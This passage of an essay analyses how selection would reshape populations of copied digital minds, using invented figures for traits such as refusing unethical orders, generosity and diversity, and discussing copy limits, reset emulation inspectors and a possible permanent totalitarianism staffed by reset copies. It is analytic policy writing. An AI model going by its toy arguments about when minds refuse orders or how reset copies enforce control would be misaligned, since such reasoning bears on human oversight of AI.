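These replies are convincing for the next few years but weaker over a long succession of minds. A trait that reduces copying by only 0.1% per round would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in 25 years of daily copying. A trait that matters only in emergencies is safer, because it doesn't reduce copying in ordinary times. But nothing maintains it in those times, so it could disappear when somebody edits the minds for another purpose.

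Path-dependence, where early choices affect which later choices are stable, could protect a trait for longer. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that people used to ethical AI might be horrified by a system that helped with wrongdoing, while people used to obedient AI might see it as an extension of their own will and expect it to do anything legal.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an obedient mind always earns 1 unit, while a mind that refuses unethical orders earns 0.8 + 0.4*r*, where *r* is the share of minds that refuse. The two earn the same when *r* is one half. If 60% of minds refuse at the start, refusing earns more and spreads to every mind, but if only 40% do, refusing dies out. In this example, the designers' first choice has a lasting effect because selection supports it.

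### How the three options would hold up

A population copied from one exemplar would change slowly at first, because selection acts on differences and the copies start out identical. Differences would appear as the copies had new experiences or edited themselves, and rival populations might introduce others. The trait most at risk of being lost is the one that made the original an exemplar. Suppose her clan gives 10% of its income to strangers and spends the rest on making copies, while a rival clan spends everything on copies. If her clan started with 99% of the population, it would fall to 1% after about 87 rounds of copying.

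Gifts between her copies would not have this cost, because the money would stay in the clan. Selection might therefore preserve her kindness towards her copies while removing it towards everyone else. In that case, a planner who had chosen kidney donors for their generosity to strangers would lose the trait that most distinguished them.

A representative sample would probably change fastest because it would start with the most variation. It would already include workaholics, people who would happily make endless copies of themselves, and people who would not mind ending those copies. Within a few years of daily copying, the population might be highly unrepresentative of humanity. The planner would have avoided judging who was best, but market competition would still favour some people over others.

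A designed mix could be the most or least stable option, depending on its proportions. Among the bold and careful minds who share their output equally, whichever kind becomes too common earns less and so gets fewer copies. If the bold minds' share rises from a third to half, for example, they earn 1 unit each while careful minds earn 1.25, so the bold minds' share falls again. A mix that has to include poorly paid auditors or poets doesn't correct itself this way. The planner would have to keep paying for them, or they might be cut from a later budget.

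### Keeping good traits without fixing mistakes

Limits on copying would be the most direct remedy. If all clans had to grow at the same rate, no trait could spread by copying faster. But Hanson thinks such limits would need strong global coordination and surveillance that would be hard to manage. Suppose 99% of the world's minds obey a rule that lets their numbers double once a year, while the other 1% double every month. The second group would be as large as the first in about seven months.

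Shulman similarly argues that a country that restricted emulations might fall behind its rivals so quickly that it would abandon its rules. He suggests that rivals could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams of emulation copies loyal to each side. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from taking military secrets home.

The same methods could enforce almost anything. Shulman says a government staffed by identical, regularly reset copies could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Such a tyranny would not depend, as human ones do, on officials who grow old, change their minds or refuse orders.

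Shared rules about how minds live might require less control. If every employer had to give its workers four hours of leisure a day, a mind that loved music would be at no disadvantage to one that didn't. A tax on copies could slow selection without stopping it. If it cut a trait's advantage from 1% to 0.1% per round, people would have 25 years to notice a change instead of two and a half. These rules would still need enforcement, but they would leave the minds free to develop.

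The planner could instead protect the traits by starting every new mind from the original files and forbidding alterations. This would prevent decline, but it could also prevent moral progress. A population protected this way in 1700 might still accept slavery. A kind woman who returned to the same saved state every evening could never learn that her advice on Monday had hurt somebody.

Whether to protect a trait depends on how likely the planner is to be right about it. Let *p* be the probability that the trait is good, *d* the probability that selection would destroy it if it were good, and *r* the probability that the successors would correct it if it were bad. If losing a good trait is as serious as keeping a bad one, protection is worthwhile when

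*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *r*

For an aversion to torture, *p* might be 0.99, *d* 0.5 and *r* 0.3. The two sides are then 0.495 and 0.003, so protecting the trait would be worthwhile even if keeping a bad trait were 100 times as serious as losing a good one. For a particular view of loyalty, *p* might be 0.6 and *d* only 0.1. With the same *r*, the sides are 0.06 and 0.12, so the planner should leave the successors free to change that view.

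This favours protecting only a few traits, especially those that help minds discover their mistakes, such as honesty and a willingness to listen to criticism. The protection could expire after a fixed time unless the successors voted to renew it. If each mind had one vote, the clan that copied itself most would decide, so it might be better to give each clan one vote. Even then, the planner could not rely much on the successors' approval, because they would have been designed to approve of themselves.

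As an additional safeguard, the planner could archive the files of every original mind, which would take few resources. Later generations could then bring back a character that selection had removed. They would have to want it back, though, and a population that had lost its love of music might see no value in restoring it.
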